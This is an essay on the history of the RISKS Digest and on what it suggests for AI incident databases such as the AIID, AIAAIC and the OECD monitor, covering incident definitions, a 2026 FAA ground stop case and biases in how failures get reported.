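# What the RISKS Digest and Other Informal Records of Computing Failures Teach AI Incident Databases

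## The RISKS Digest and the AI incident databases that came after it

The RISKS Digest was an online periodical about how computers harm or endanger people. Its full name was the ACM Forum on Risks to the Public in Computers and Related Systems, after the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society of computer scientists. Peter G. Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, started it on 1 August 1985 and moderated it until April 2026, the month before he died. Readers sent him accounts of botched rocket launches, false arrests, telephone outages and malfunctioning garage-door openers. He selected and edited them, often added a comment or a pun, and sent them out by e-mail and over the discussion network Usenet, where RISKS was called comp.risks.

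Several public databases now collect AI failures, much as RISKS collects computing failures. The best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. RISKS, the AIID and AIAAIC are informal archives, meaning public records of failures that volunteers or a small non-profit keep without legal power to demand reports. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation, but it cannot demand reports either. The AIID opened to the public only in 2020, and the forty years of RISKS are about the longest precedent its editors could consult.

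### Failure reports before RISKS

RISKS grew out of *Software Engineering Notes* (SEN), a newsletter Neumann founded in 1976 for the ACM's special interest group on software engineering. By his own account in a 2013 oral history with Yost, he edited it for nineteen years. He used his editorials to report on systems that had not worked as their builders expected.

By June 1983 Neumann had enough of these cases to make a list, which he posted to network bulletin boards as a warm-up for a conference panel on computers and human safety. His *Computer Disasters* (1983) has about twenty entries, most with the volume and number of SEN where readers could look up the case. Microwave therapy had killed an arthritic patient by making the patient's pacemaker race. In a simulation, an F-16 fighter had flipped over on crossing the equator. Neumann sorted the cases into four groups: system, software, hardware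 and software together, and "computer as catalyst". The last group included an Air New Zealand crash in which nobody had told the pilots about new course data. He asked readers for more cases and mentioned that another researcher, John Shore, was also compiling a list.

The posting is already a small incident database, with citations and a rough classification, but it lacked a wide audience. In *Reflections on Computer-Related Risks* (Communications of the ACM, 2008), Neumann suspected that in SEN he had only been preaching to the converted.

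### The ACM Council and "Star Wars"

The push for something more public came from the ACM's governing Council, which had been arguing about how far a professional society should go in speaking about the uses of computers. Kennedy (2025), in *The Boundaries of Responsibility*, traces the background to 1981, when the US Office of Technology Assessment and the OECD each published a study warning of society's "vulnerability" to computer failure. Computer scientists answered with a public statement in 1984. Since the Vietnam War some of them had wanted the ACM to speak out against military uses of computing and military research money, and the statement turned them down, taking a narrower view of what the profession was responsible for. (Kennedy probably means the resolution that the ACM Council passed on 8 October 1984, which later stood at the head of the first issue of RISKS.)

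Adele Goldberg, the ACM's president, described the Council's discussions to members in the February 1985 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the society's magazine. She asked Neumann to set up a forum. He also took over from Dan McCracken as chairman of the ACM's Committee on Computers and Public Policy, under which the forum was to run.

Accounts differ on how much the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) had to do with the forum's creation. SDI was President Reagan's plan for a computer-controlled shield against nuclear missiles, and its critics called it Star Wars. Garfinkel writes in *The Dean of Disaster*, a 1993 profile of Neumann for *Wired*, that some Council members wanted the ACM to condemn SDI publicly as too risky, the rest refused, and the forum was the compromise. Garfinkel had interviewed Neumann, which makes the story more credible, but he gives no source for it. Neumann's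 2008 essay mentions only "considerable debate" in the Council. Peter Denning, who sat on the Council that approved the forum, did not mention SDI when he wrote for the tenth-anniversary issue, RISKS Digest (1995). He remembered hoping that the forum would bring some order to chaotic discussions of computer risk, and fearing that a few loud people would take it over or that interest would die within a couple of years.

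The contents of the first issue make Garfinkel's version easy to believe. Neumann (1986), in *RISKS-1.46*, listed ten items for it. First came the Council's resolution, an agenda for the future and a list of computer-related incidents, which Neumann had culled from SEN. The next four all concerned weapons or military computing:

- the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon programme that paid for research on artificial intelligence among other things;
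- SDI itself, and David Parnas's break with it;
- an analysis by Herb Lin of software for missile defence;
- Denning's short review of *Weapons and Hope*, Freeman Dyson's book on nuclear arms.

The remaining three dealt with the responsible use of computers, software safety and a conference in Rome.

Parnas, a prominent software engineer, was in the news that summer because he had resigned from the panel advising the Pentagon on SDI's computing. He had also sent in eight short essays explaining why nobody could trust the software. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, his main objection was that no one could test the programs unless the United States was under attack. *Communications of the ACM* later reprinted the essays, and its editors described the reprint as part of the Risks Forum's activity.

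The forum's stated remit was much wider than missile defence. The anniversary post *Complex Systems Break in Complex Ways* (2015) reproduces an early statement of intent, which lists safety, reliability, fault tolerance, security, privacy, integrity and guaranteed service as topics, along with both deficient systems and techniques for building better ones. In practice, SDI took up much of the first volume. Of the 45 issues Neumann sent out between August 1985 and the end of January 1986, 25 have SDI or Star Wars in their contents lists. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, the disaster dominated the volume's last four issues, which all appeared within four days.

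The SDI discussion also included opposing views. *RISKS-1.2* (Neumann, 1985), the second issue, printed a reply to Parnas from Martin Moore, who had written most of the central software that destroys errant missiles at Cape Canaveral. Moore pointed out that nobody could fully test that system either, since a full test would mean blowing up a missile, but he still judged the risk of failure acceptably low. Jim Horning reported on a day he had spent with the panel Parnas had left. He wrote that its members were neither crazies nor charlatans, and that they accepted Parnas's verdict that present techniques could not produce the software then planned. They were not yet convinced that it was impossible to change the problem into a solvable one.

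One reader, Bob Carter, complained that all this duplicated an existing mailing list on arms control and that Neumann was casting his net "altogether too widely". Neumann partly agreed, promised to keep duplicated material at the end of each issue, and carried on.

SDI was an odd founding subject for an archive of failures because nobody had built it. Neumann's list of past incidents gave the debaters evidence, but they were arguing about a future system. RISKS therefore mixed accounts of what had happened with opinions about what might happen, and it continued to do so. Anyone who wants to use its archive as a record of incidents has to separate the two first.

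(A note on the date, because the mistake could easily spread. Neumann (2018), in *Annual Report of the ACM Committee on Computers and Public Policy (CCPP)*, at one point has the forum starting in August 1986. That is a slip. Further down in the same report he gives 1 August 1985 for the first issue, and his summary of the complete first volume carries the date 31 May 1986.)

### From a reader's e-mail to a book

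An item usually began as an e-mail to the RISKS address at SRI, but some arrived indirectly. In August 1985 Don Malpass typed out a *Wall Street Journal* article for another mailing list, about a CBS engineering executive who had downloaded a program that promised better graphics and lost the 900 programs stored on his computer. Neumann included the message in his second issue under the heading "A Trojan Horse Bites Man".

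Neumann set out his conditions at the foot of the digest. By 1995 a contribution had to be "relevant, sound, in good taste, objective, cogent, coherent, concise, and nonrepetitious", and he did not accept anonymous mail. An older description of the list, forwarded to readers at MIT in *Reason for this meeting* (tytso, 1987), also asked contributors to avoid overt political statements, which is surprising given how the forum began. Anyone could write in, but Neumann chose what to publish, and he informally consulted members of his committee when a contribution looked controversial. He added his own remarks to the text in square brackets, signed PGN. He interrupted Carter's letter of complaint this way half a dozen times, so readers see the criticism and his replies together.

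In 1993 Neumann was publishing two to four issues a week. He guessed that the digest had 100,000 readers but told Garfinkel that he really had no idea. The pace later fell, and Neumann (2024), in *Annual Report Relating to the ACM Risks Forum*, counted 33 issues for the year to June 2024. Back issues stayed available on SRI's file server and on a searchable website that Lindsay Marshall ran at Newcastle University in England.

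Material from the digest reached print by three routes, the most regular of which was SEN. Neumann condensed the highlights of RISKS into a section for each regular issue of SEN, every two months until it went quarterly in 2017. Contributors who did not want to appear there had to say so. For several years he also printed an annual index of cases in SEN, *Illustrative Risks to the Public*, which began as the incident list in the first issue of RISKS. The index eventually grew too long to print, and later too large for him to keep up to date.

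"Inside Risks", a column in *Communications of the ACM*, reached many more people. Denning, by then the magazine's editor-in-chief, and others urged Neumann to start it, and it first appeared in July 1990. It filled one page inside the back cover every month for eighteen years, a total of 216 columns. In 2008 a later editor, Moshe Vardi, told Neumann that the columns were the magazine's most popular pieces and that he wanted the page for something else. Longer articles followed, typically three a year, bringing the total to 254 by October 2023. The column was vetted much more heavily than the digest. Committee members reviewed every column, some columns appeared only after intense exchanges with their authors, and reviewers occasionally became co-authors.

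A columnist, unlike the writer of a single posting, could also look across the whole archive. In an *Inside RISKS* column on medical electronics, Jacky observed that the forum had plenty of annoying errors, expensive breakdowns and potential hazards, but very few documented deaths or serious injuries that were unequivocally the fault of a computer system's design. The exception he gave was a series of accidents with a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine between 1985 and 1987.

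The third route was the book *Computer-Related Risks* (1995), which drew heavily on SEN and the early years of RISKS. Denning credited RISKS with giving designers "a solid base of information about what can go wrong" and described the book as a summary and analysis of that material.

Neumann chose what entered the digest, condensed it for SEN, commissioned and edited the columns, and wrote the book. His role throughout gave RISKS a consistency that contributors praised, and Denning credited much of the forum's success to his "gentle but firm hand". But it also meant that a case he left out of the digest had little chance of appearing later in SEN, the columns or the book.

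### The AI Incident Database

Work on the AIID began in 2018, and the database opened to the public in 2020. It started as a project of the Partnership on AI, an organisation funded by technology companies, with a board split between companies and non-profit groups. A separate non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database. McGregor (2020) argued for it in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* on the grounds that companies were repeating one another's mistakes because practitioners had no formal way to find out about past ones.

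The AIID, like RISKS, grew from lists that individuals had been keeping on their own. McGregor names three earlier lists, kept in Google Docs and on the code-sharing site GitHub by Catherine Olsson, Patrick Hall and Charlie Pownall. Olsson worked in technology, Hall in legal practice and Pownall in reputation management. McGregor calls these efforts admirable, but users had to page through links to find cases relevant to a particular product, and each list reflected one person's view. The launch announcement, Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, thanks more people for contributing their collections, including Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville and four researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

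McGregor's models were institutional records: those of accidents and incidents in American aviation, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, which gives every publicly known security flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Neither his paper nor the launch announcement mentions RISKS.

RISKS covered AI from the start, so a lack of AI material cannot explain the omission. In the second issue, a reader named Art Smith asked whether the doctor, the programmer or the publisher takes the blame when an AI diagnostic program misleads a doctor. The third issue had an item on whether some medical AI systems would need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. In October 2017, a year before work on the AIID started, Parnas wrote an "Inside Risks" article on the real risks of artificial intelligence, using incidents from the early days of AI research. McGregor's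 paper was a short one about a piece of software, and short papers leave out most history, but the omission still suggests that the AIID's founders were not consciously building on RISKS.

The AIID gives each incident a number and files every document about it under that number. RISKS numbered its issues, so a reader could cite RISKS-1.43, but it didn't number events. Its messages about the Challenger disaster are spread over eleven headings in four issues, and a reader who wants all of them has to search. McGregor also kept many accounts together because people disagree about what happened. The Partnership's members disagreed about a lot, and he designed the database to hold their rival accounts and labels without choosing between them. It even left incidents untitled at first, partly because agreeing on titles would have been too hard. In RISKS, Neumann had handled disagreement by printing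 letters that disagreed and answering them in brackets.

McGregor's premise was that avoiding repeated failures "requires making past failures known". Neumann had done so for decades, and he wrote in 2018 that his greatest frustration was how much of his 1995 book remained valid. He said many of the same problems were recurring and much of the book's advice had apparently been ignored. Publicity may be necessary without being enough, and Neumann's experience is a reason to expect less from publication alone than the AIID's founders seem to have hoped.

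### AIAAIC and the OECD monitor

Pownall's list fed the AIID and also continued separately, becoming AIAAIC, which stands for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies. As the name suggests, its scope is broader than the AIID's. It includes algorithmic and automated systems that few engineers would call artificial intelligence, as well as public disputes over systems that nobody has shown to have injured anyone. That breadth makes AIAAIC closer to RISKS than the AIID is, and like RISKS, it began with one person deciding what to include.

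The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, launched its monitor in 2023, four decades after its study of vulnerable computerised societies. Unlike the others, the monitor finds cases with software rather than through reader submissions. The software searches news coverage for articles that appear to describe an AI system causing or threatening harm, and groups those that seem to concern the same event. This takes far less labour per case than Neumann's method, but it makes the monitor depend heavily on what journalists choose to write about.

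### Incident, near miss, hazard and report

These archives use the same few terms, though the wording of the definitions varies. The second issue of Neumann's RISKS Digest, from August 1985, contains an example of each term.

An *incident* is an event in which, according to somebody, a system caused harm or nearly did. One example is a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant that injured 135 people. The plant's computer program could not yet recognise the chemical involved, and an operator misread its results. The definition includes "according to somebody" because informal archives are based largely on press accounts and letters, and seldom on investigations of their own.

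A *near miss* is an incident that almost caused harm. For example, at Aurora, Illinois, someone cut a cable that carried radar data to the regional air traffic control centre. The backups were inadequate, and there were several close calls as the system repeatedly failed and recovered. Aviation specialists call a cockpit fire an "incident" if the crew quickly puts it out and an "accident" if it burns the crew. AI databases generally use "incident" for both.

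A *hazard* is a circumstance that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. The US weather service's parent agency did not repair a broken weather buoy for three months, and for most of that time the buoy was only a hazard. Then forecasters missed a storm, three lobstermen died at sea, and a judge awarded their families $1.25 million.

A *report* is one document about an incident, such as a newspaper article. Neumann cited the *New York Times* of 14 and 24 August for the Union Carbide leak, which makes two reports of one incident. An incident can have many more reports. When McGregor described the AIID in 2020, its incident number 3 had 18. That incident covered both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, which the database counted as one incident even though they happened five months apart and on different continents.

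## Deciding what counts as an incident

An AI database would reject most of the examples in Neumann's second issue, including the cut radar cable at Aurora and the broken weather buoy, because they didn't involve AI. Every archive needs a rule about which failures to accept, and the basic choice is between a wide scope and a narrow one. A wide scope lets the editor accept a case before anyone knows what caused it or whether it matters, but the collection becomes so mixed that it is hard to count. A narrow scope gives more uniform records, but the editor has to know more about each case before accepting it, and cases just outside the scope go unrecorded.

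### The wide scope of RISKS

Neumann included almost anything in which a computer played a part. *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* (Neumann, 2015), a late version of his index, has 39 headings, from space, defence and commercial aviation to telephone fraud, "April Foolery and Spoofs" and "Other Aggravation". Its entries record deaths, but also a turtle that got tangled in a discarded beacon and set off a Coast Guard search, and an internet blind date in China at which the couple turned out to be married to each other. Neumann kept a few stories he doubted and marked them "bogus???". He also listed a few successes, such as a car's GPS system that pinpointed a hit-and-run driver, and asked readers for more, though he thought there were very few real successes.

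This breadth let him file a case without knowing its cause. When a database crash lost names from Canada's firearms registry, he listed hardware malfunction, design flaw and human error as possible causes, each with a question mark. When a company's bad quarterly results appeared online early and trading halted, the first reports blamed hackers, but the results had simply been posted too soon. The editor of a hacking archive would have had to accept the case and later remove it, whereas in RISKS it only needed a correction.

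RISKS also recorded some kinds of problems well before AI incident databases existed. By early 2004 it had included a report of a driver who trusted a car navigation system and ended up inside a supermarket. In March 2002 *Software Engineering Notes* carried a discussion from the digest about doctors' dependence on computers. Neither item had to involve a death or a proven software fault to be included. Trusting a machine's advice too much is now a standard concern with AI, and RISKS has early examples of it because Neumann didn't require a serious accident.

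The number of lines in the index is not a reliable count of either events or harms. The index lists a failed online chat with the Dutch royal family twice, once mainly as a system flaw and once as a security problem. A propane company's botched database conversion also appears twice, in different words. Other lines cover many events. One includes "lots of screw-ups" during the changeover to the euro, and another gathers complaints about several unrelated programs that altered people's text. Some entries, like the discovery of a record prime number, describe no failure at all. A researcher who wanted to count events or harms would have to go back to the digest and sort the cases again.

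By January 2015 Neumann was so far behind with the index that its first heading, "Recent yet-to-be-merged items", still held cases that *Software Engineering Notes* had printed in March 2002.

### Incidents, issues and variants in the AIID

The AI Incident Database started with a narrower rule and soon had trouble at its edges. Two years after the launch it held more than 300 incidents and 2,000 reports, and its review queue had filled with submissions that seemed important but did not meet the criteria. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed three definitions to deal with them:

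- An *incident* is "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated".
- An *issue* is harm that somebody attributes to an AI system but that "has yet to occur or be detected".
- A *variant* is a further incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as one already on file.

The word "alleged" lets editors record an incident based on an accusation, without waiting for an investigation that may never happen.

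McGregor and colleagues took the idea of an issue from computer security. The CVE system for numbering security flaws distinguishes a known weakness in server software from an actual leak of private data. An administrator who hears of the weakness should fix it without waiting for a leak, and an issue is likewise meant to warn people who run AI systems before anyone gets hurt.

Their test case was facial recognition at checkpoints where Israeli security forces screen Palestinians. The database had received at least nine reports about it, but the editors had not accepted them as incidents because none described a known misidentification. The editors could have argued that the system's mere existence harmed Palestinians' rights to privacy and equal treatment. But the AIID also required that the harm would not have happened without the AI, and human guards might have done much the same harm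 unaided. The new category let the editors keep the reports without deciding whether the AI had caused harm. The words "or be detected" also apply here, because a system that scans many faces may well have misidentified people before any reporter heard of it.

Variants are meant to save labour. If every misidentification at a checkpoint became a separate incident, each would take an editor's time and then need further investigation and classification. The problem is worse with a text or image generator, which can produce thousands of similar harms. The proposed solution is to file these under the first incident of the kind and extend its number, so that AIID:3.2 would mean variant 2 of incident 3 in the AIID. Other databases, perhaps run by national governments, could use the same scheme with their own prefixes.

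That solves the problem of workload better than that of judgement. To call something a variant, an editor has to know that it had the same causes as the earlier case, but a newspaper article about a chatbot seldom explains why it went wrong.

### How the OECD and AIAAIC define an incident

The OECD's definitions date from May 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew them up after a review of more than thirty frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of one of four kinds:

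- injury or damage to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The definition of an AI hazard is the same, except that the system "could plausibly lead to" such harm. The OECD still uses these definitions for its monitor, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

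The two sets of definitions look alike. McGregor gave the OECD feedback on its paper, and the AIID's 2022 paper acknowledges the OECD's work as an influence. But the two databases still classify some cases differently. A near miss is an incident in the AIID but only a hazard at the OECD, so they would have classified the close calls at Aurora differently if an AI had cut off the radar data.

An analyst who accepted that the surveillance at the checkpoints itself violated human rights could call it an incident under the OECD's rule, even without a misidentification. But the AIID's editors wanted to file the same reports as an issue.

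*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event" that "becomes public" and takes the form of a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". This reads like a manual for handling corporate crises, which makes sense given Charlie Pownall's background in reputation management. The quoted words do not mention AI, so that limit has to come from the repository's title and its editors. The definition also excludes events that never become public, however much harm they do.

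"Sudden" is the most limiting word in the definition. Li and colleagues point out that some harms don't happen at a single moment, such as a gradual loss of human creativity or damage to the climate. They expect such harms to be largely missing from both AIAAIC and the AIID, which treats an incident as a single event. The OECD's "circumstance or series of events" could include them, but its monitor depends on news coverage, so it can still easily miss slow harms that never produce a newsworthy event.

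Agreement on one definition of an incident does not seem close. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reports that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

### What is "AI", and when is it "implicated"?

Most of the hard cases depend on how two words are defined. The first is "AI", a label people tend to stop using for a technique once it becomes ordinary. Chess was a standard problem in AI research for decades, but Neumann's 2015 index has a heading for "The Game of Chess" separate from "Robots and Artificial Intelligence". He may have done this only because he had enough chess stories to fill a heading, but a reader who looked only under AI would miss them.

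The label can also cover ordinary software. The AIID's incident 3 concerns the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, in which flight-control software pushed the nose down when a sensor gave a false reading. Few engineers would call that program AI. In September 2026 the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, featured incident 1697, in which a California police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. Reading number plates from photographs was once a research problem, but police departments now buy systems that do it.

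The officer's case also raises the question of how much a system must contribute before it is "implicated". The plate reader appears to have worked as its makers intended, and the officer misused it. The AIID requires that the harm would not have happened without the AI. That is probably true if the officer had no other way to follow these people's movements, but probably not if he could have used other police records. The case is easier to settle under the OECD's definition, which explicitly covers misuse.

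Taken literally, the AIID's test can exclude cases that most people would want in the database. Suppose a company replaces a prejudiced recruiter with a program that rejects exactly the same applicants. They would have been rejected without the AI, so the program would not have caused an incident. The OECD's "directly or indirectly" is too broad, because it sets no limit on how long the chain of causes may be. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie had to draw a similar line before he could count deaths related to computers.

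### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

All these rules apply to a failure in American air traffic control. On the afternoon of Friday, 13 November 2026, data became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct planes between airports, and the US government stopped departures nationwide. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports the Federal Aviation Administration's count of about 12,462 cancelled flights, though the agency warned that the stop did not directly cause all of them.

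Three days earlier, the agency had extended an AI tool called SMART to the whole country. According to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026), a team near Washington uses SMART to analyse flight schedules, weather forecasts and hundreds of other data streams. The team sends recommendations to the agency's command centre, which relays them to controllers for consideration. SMART does not direct aircraft itself.

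Tangermann (2026), in *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*, asked the same day whether the timing was a coincidence, and reported that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had answered a question about SMART with "We're looking at that." The tool's maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied any connection. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reported that by that evening the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, was saying SMART could not possibly have affected what happened, because it was not connected to STARS or ERAM, the FAA's main air traffic control systems.

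Duffy's explanation is not quite enough, because the communications network failed, and a tool can strain a network without being connected to STARS or ERAM. The engineering evidence is stronger. The agency traced the trouble to a flood of connection attempts, about 1,000 every four or five seconds, and its early findings pointed to radar equipment in Texas and a radio facility in Arkansas. The network steadied after the agency's contractor, L3Harris, blocked both sites. On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper wire to fibre had made worse. Officials had been criticising L3Harris for weeks, so the company had good reason to blame SMART if it could. The agency's public account, dated 15 November, still described the root cause as under investigation, but nothing in the published evidence points to AI.

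On that evidence, the rules give these answers:

| Rule | Does the ground stop qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| RISKS | Yes | A computer network failed and disrupted travel. |
| AIID incident | No | The flights would have stopped without SMART. |
| AIID issue | No | The harm has already happened, in full view. |
| AIID variant | No | A variant has to be an incident first. |
| OECD incident | No | Critical infrastructure failed, but no AI led to the failure, even indirectly. |
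| OECD hazard | No | Incompatible routers are not an AI system that could cause harm. |
| AIAAIC incident | Arguably | It was a sudden, public disruption, but the link to AI is only a suspicion. |

An editor deciding on the afternoon of the ground stop could have answered differently. Reporters were asking about SMART, and a cabinet member had said that officials were looking into it. Because the AIID's definition includes the word "alleged", that might have been enough for an entry, depending on whether a pointed question counts as an allegation. Editors will face this problem more often as AI spreads, because some AI tool will be in use near almost every large failure. On the same day as the ground stop, according to an ABC News headline, Microsoft apologised for an e-mail disruption and said that AI agents were not responsible.

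Bot Mutiny, a website that publishes reports on AI mishaps, handled such a case another way in *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026). It put the officials' denial in the headline, along with a warning that the root cause was still unproven. It also listed the news reports it had relied on and acknowledged that it had read no government filing. This approach is close to Neumann's practice with doubtful stories. It keeps the suspicion on record so readers can check it later, but anyone who counts the site's entries as AI failures will count this one too.

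The SMART rollout is a separate case, and it fits an AI database better than the ground stop does. In October, House Democrats had asked for an audit of the software. They wrote that controllers had received limited training on it, and worried that it might interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". The AIID could file this as an issue. The OECD could call it a hazard, since Perset and Aranda count elements of a system's design, training and operating context as possible hazards. AIAAIC, which collects controversies, could also include the public argument over the software.

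Leaving the ground stop out of AI databases is probably right, but it makes the failure harder to connect with similar ones. Hanson recalls a 2009 outage that delayed 820 flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router that a Harris technician had misconfigured. Harris later merged into L3Harris, so the most useful precedent for the 2026 failure is another router failure involving a predecessor of the same contractor. An engineer would need an archive as broad as RISKS to find both in one place.

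### When the definition changes

Each change of definition also changes what the incident count measures. The AIID's 2022 proposal could raise or lower its incident count. Repeated failures that editors might once have entered separately would become variants of one incident, so the count could level off while the harm kept growing. Editors who had stretched the old rule to fit an important case could now call it an issue, which would lower the count. If a researcher added issues and variants to the total, the same change would look like a surge in incidents.

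The OECD's monitor has changed too. It began in 2023, before the OECD had approved its definitions, and was still called the AI Incidents Monitor in the 2024 paper. It is now the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the OECD offers a chart of incidents and hazards together. A total that includes hazards cannot be compared with an earlier count of incidents. Even the OECD's figures for incidents alone would not match the AIID's, because the OECD treats near misses as hazards.

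Researchers can allow for these changes because they are written down. Changes in what editors and journalists call AI are much harder to allow for, because people can start to see a plate reader as AI, or stop seeing a chess program that way, while the written rules stay the same. The safest course is to go back to the individual cases and apply one definition to all of them. Li and colleagues did this when they combined the AIID with AIAAIC and reviewed the entries by hand, keeping 499 incidents in which they judged generative AI to be at fault. They left out the OECD's monitor because software had selected its cases and its definition of an incident was broader.

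## Finding incidents, and which ones are missed

However an archive defines an incident, its editors can only apply the definition to cases they hear about. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters between a harm and an entry in a public AI database. McGregor, who started the AIID, is one of the authors. The filters are:

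1. Detection: the harm happens, and somebody could notice it.
2. Attribution: somebody recognises it as a failure of an AI system.
3. Recording: somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
4. Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. Capture: the database picks up the report.
6. Scope: the report fits the database's definition.

RISKS had the same filters, with "computer" in place of "AI".

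Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where people don't speak English. No single borrower can afford to pursue the matter, and no journalist writes about it. Eventually the lender replaces the system, and nobody ever describes the pattern. An incident is much easier to find when an American chatbot produces something shocking, because users share the output and the company issues a statement.

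People can also blame a computer for a human error. Neumann's index includes a case in which Argos, a British shop, offered a £300 television for £3. He marked it as human error, "but blamed on computer".

Losses compound from one filter to the next. If half of the cases reaching each of the six filters passed it, only one in 64 would reach the database. Biases compound too. If one kind of harm were twice as likely as another to pass each filter, it would be 64 times as likely to reach the database. These figures are only an illustration, since Mengesha and colleagues do not quantify the filters.

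### How RISKS found its cases

Neumann relied on his readers to find cases. In the 1980s most people with access to e-mail or Usenet worked at universities, research laboratories or technology companies, so the early readers of RISKS were largely computing specialists. They could recognise software faults that other people would have blamed on bad luck, and they reported problems that few newspapers would have covered. Neumann's 2015 index has entries on a Macintosh update that interfered with a web server's settings, on apostrophes that confuse programs written in Perl, and on look-alike letters in web addresses.

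The RISKS archive leaned towards the kinds of trouble its readers ran into. A failure in a welfare office or a small factory reached the archive only if it happened near a reader or appeared in a newspaper that one of them read.

Many contributions were press cuttings, which readers summarised or typed out. The digest was in English, so a failure in a non-English-speaking country could appear only if there was an English-language report of it or a reader was willing to write one. The index does include some of these failures, such as a mistaken keystroke that took half of Norway's banks offline for a week, and a Belgian payday that came a day late. But a failure covered only by a local paper in Oslo or Liège was less likely to reach Neumann than a similar one covered by a local paper in Ohio.

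Neumann wrote that the index contained mainly publicly reported cases, and that he knew of others whose existence "for one reason or another has not seen the light of day". He did not give the reasons, though companies often have strong ones for keeping failures quiet. He also kept asking readers for new cases "along with suitable references", which favoured failures that somebody had already written up.

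Because nobody searched systematically, a quiet month in RISKS could mean that fewer systems had failed or just that readers were busy.

### Which failures get into the newspapers

Both RISKS and the AI databases depend heavily on journalists, so it helps to know which failures journalists write about. *Thirty Years of Software Problems in the News* (Ko, Dosono and Duriseti, 2014) searched three large news archives for English-language articles published between January 1980 and July 2012.

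To choose a search word, they tried eight and read 260 articles for each. "Glitch" was the only one that usually referred to software, in 60% of its articles. "Bug" did so in 11%, because it more often meant an insect or an illness.

That choice excluded many articles. Based on their sample, one of the three archives held about 30,000 articles that used "glitch" about software and up to 49,000 that used one of the other seven words, though some articles will have used several of these words. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed privacy and security problems, which journalists tend not to call glitches.

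The search produced 386,381 articles from 6,882 news sources. A program then grouped articles that used similar words and appeared within a week of each other. This gave 58,577 clusters, each meant to be one story. The researchers spent about 1,000 hours reading 6,705 clusters and found that only 3,977 (59%) were about software problems. From that share, they estimated that the whole collection contained about 35,000 such stories.

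North American outlets published 63% of the stories, European ones 13% and Australian ones 8%. Just 190 sources accounted for 80% of the articles. Searching only in English exaggerates North America's share, and an archive of English press cuttings has the same bias.

The amount of coverage had little to do with the amount of harm. The biggest story by far was the aftermath of the year 2000 bug, with 17,193 articles, although the bug had few notable consequences. Electronic voting took up half of the top ten, which also included late results at the Atlanta Olympics. Of the 100 most heavily covered stories, 66 were about people having to wait for something, usually for hours. Ko and colleagues describe these stories as "often more curious in their consequences than they were consequential".

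Of those 100 stories, only the one about the sudden acceleration of Toyota cars involved deaths. The researchers found 47 stories that reported deaths, so the other 46 received less coverage than any of the top 100. They include a fire-suppression system that malfunctioned on a Russian nuclear submarine and killed 20 people. The search word probably explains part of this, since a journalist is likely to choose a graver word than "glitch" when people have died. Even so, an editor who ranked these failures by press coverage would badly misjudge their importance.

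### The estimate of 15,000 deaths

The 47 stories reported at least 1,691 deaths that somebody blamed partly on software. Ko and colleagues scaled this up from the 3,977 software stories they had read to all 35,000:

1,691 × 35,000 ÷ 3,977 ≈ 14,900

They rounded the result to 15,000 deaths since 1980, or about 40 a month.

This figure is probably much too high as an estimate of *reported* deaths, because the stories they read were not a random sample. They read every cluster with six or more articles but only a random selection of the smaller ones, to focus on the stories that had received the most attention. Multiplying by 8.8 assumes that the roughly 31,000 unread stories, with at most five articles each, contained fatal accidents at the same rate and on the same scale as the heavily covered ones. This is unlikely for large plane crashes, even though only articles containing "glitch" counted.

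A few disasters also dominate the total. The stories that gave a number averaged 38 deaths, but the median was eight. The largest reported 270, which becomes nearly 2,400 after scaling. Some accidents may appear more than once, because the program closed a story after a week without a similar article. Coverage of an official inquiry a year after a crash would have become a new story with the same deaths.

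A sounder method would count the deaths in the large clusters once and scale up only those in the random selection of small ones. The paper doesn't report the two groups separately, so readers cannot do this for themselves, but the answer would probably be much closer to 1,691 than to 15,000. (The estimate of injuries has a separate problem. The 1,064 injuries in the sample scale up to about 9,400, and the paper gives 12,500.)

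None of this puts an upper limit on the number of deaths software has contributed to. Both figures leave out deaths that no newspaper linked to software and deaths reported only in other languages.

### Why there were fewer stories after 2000

The number of stories peaked in 2000 and then fell. Most of the fall was in North America, where the count dropped from several hundred stories a month to about 100, while stories from Asia, India and Africa became more common. Ko and colleagues consider several explanations.

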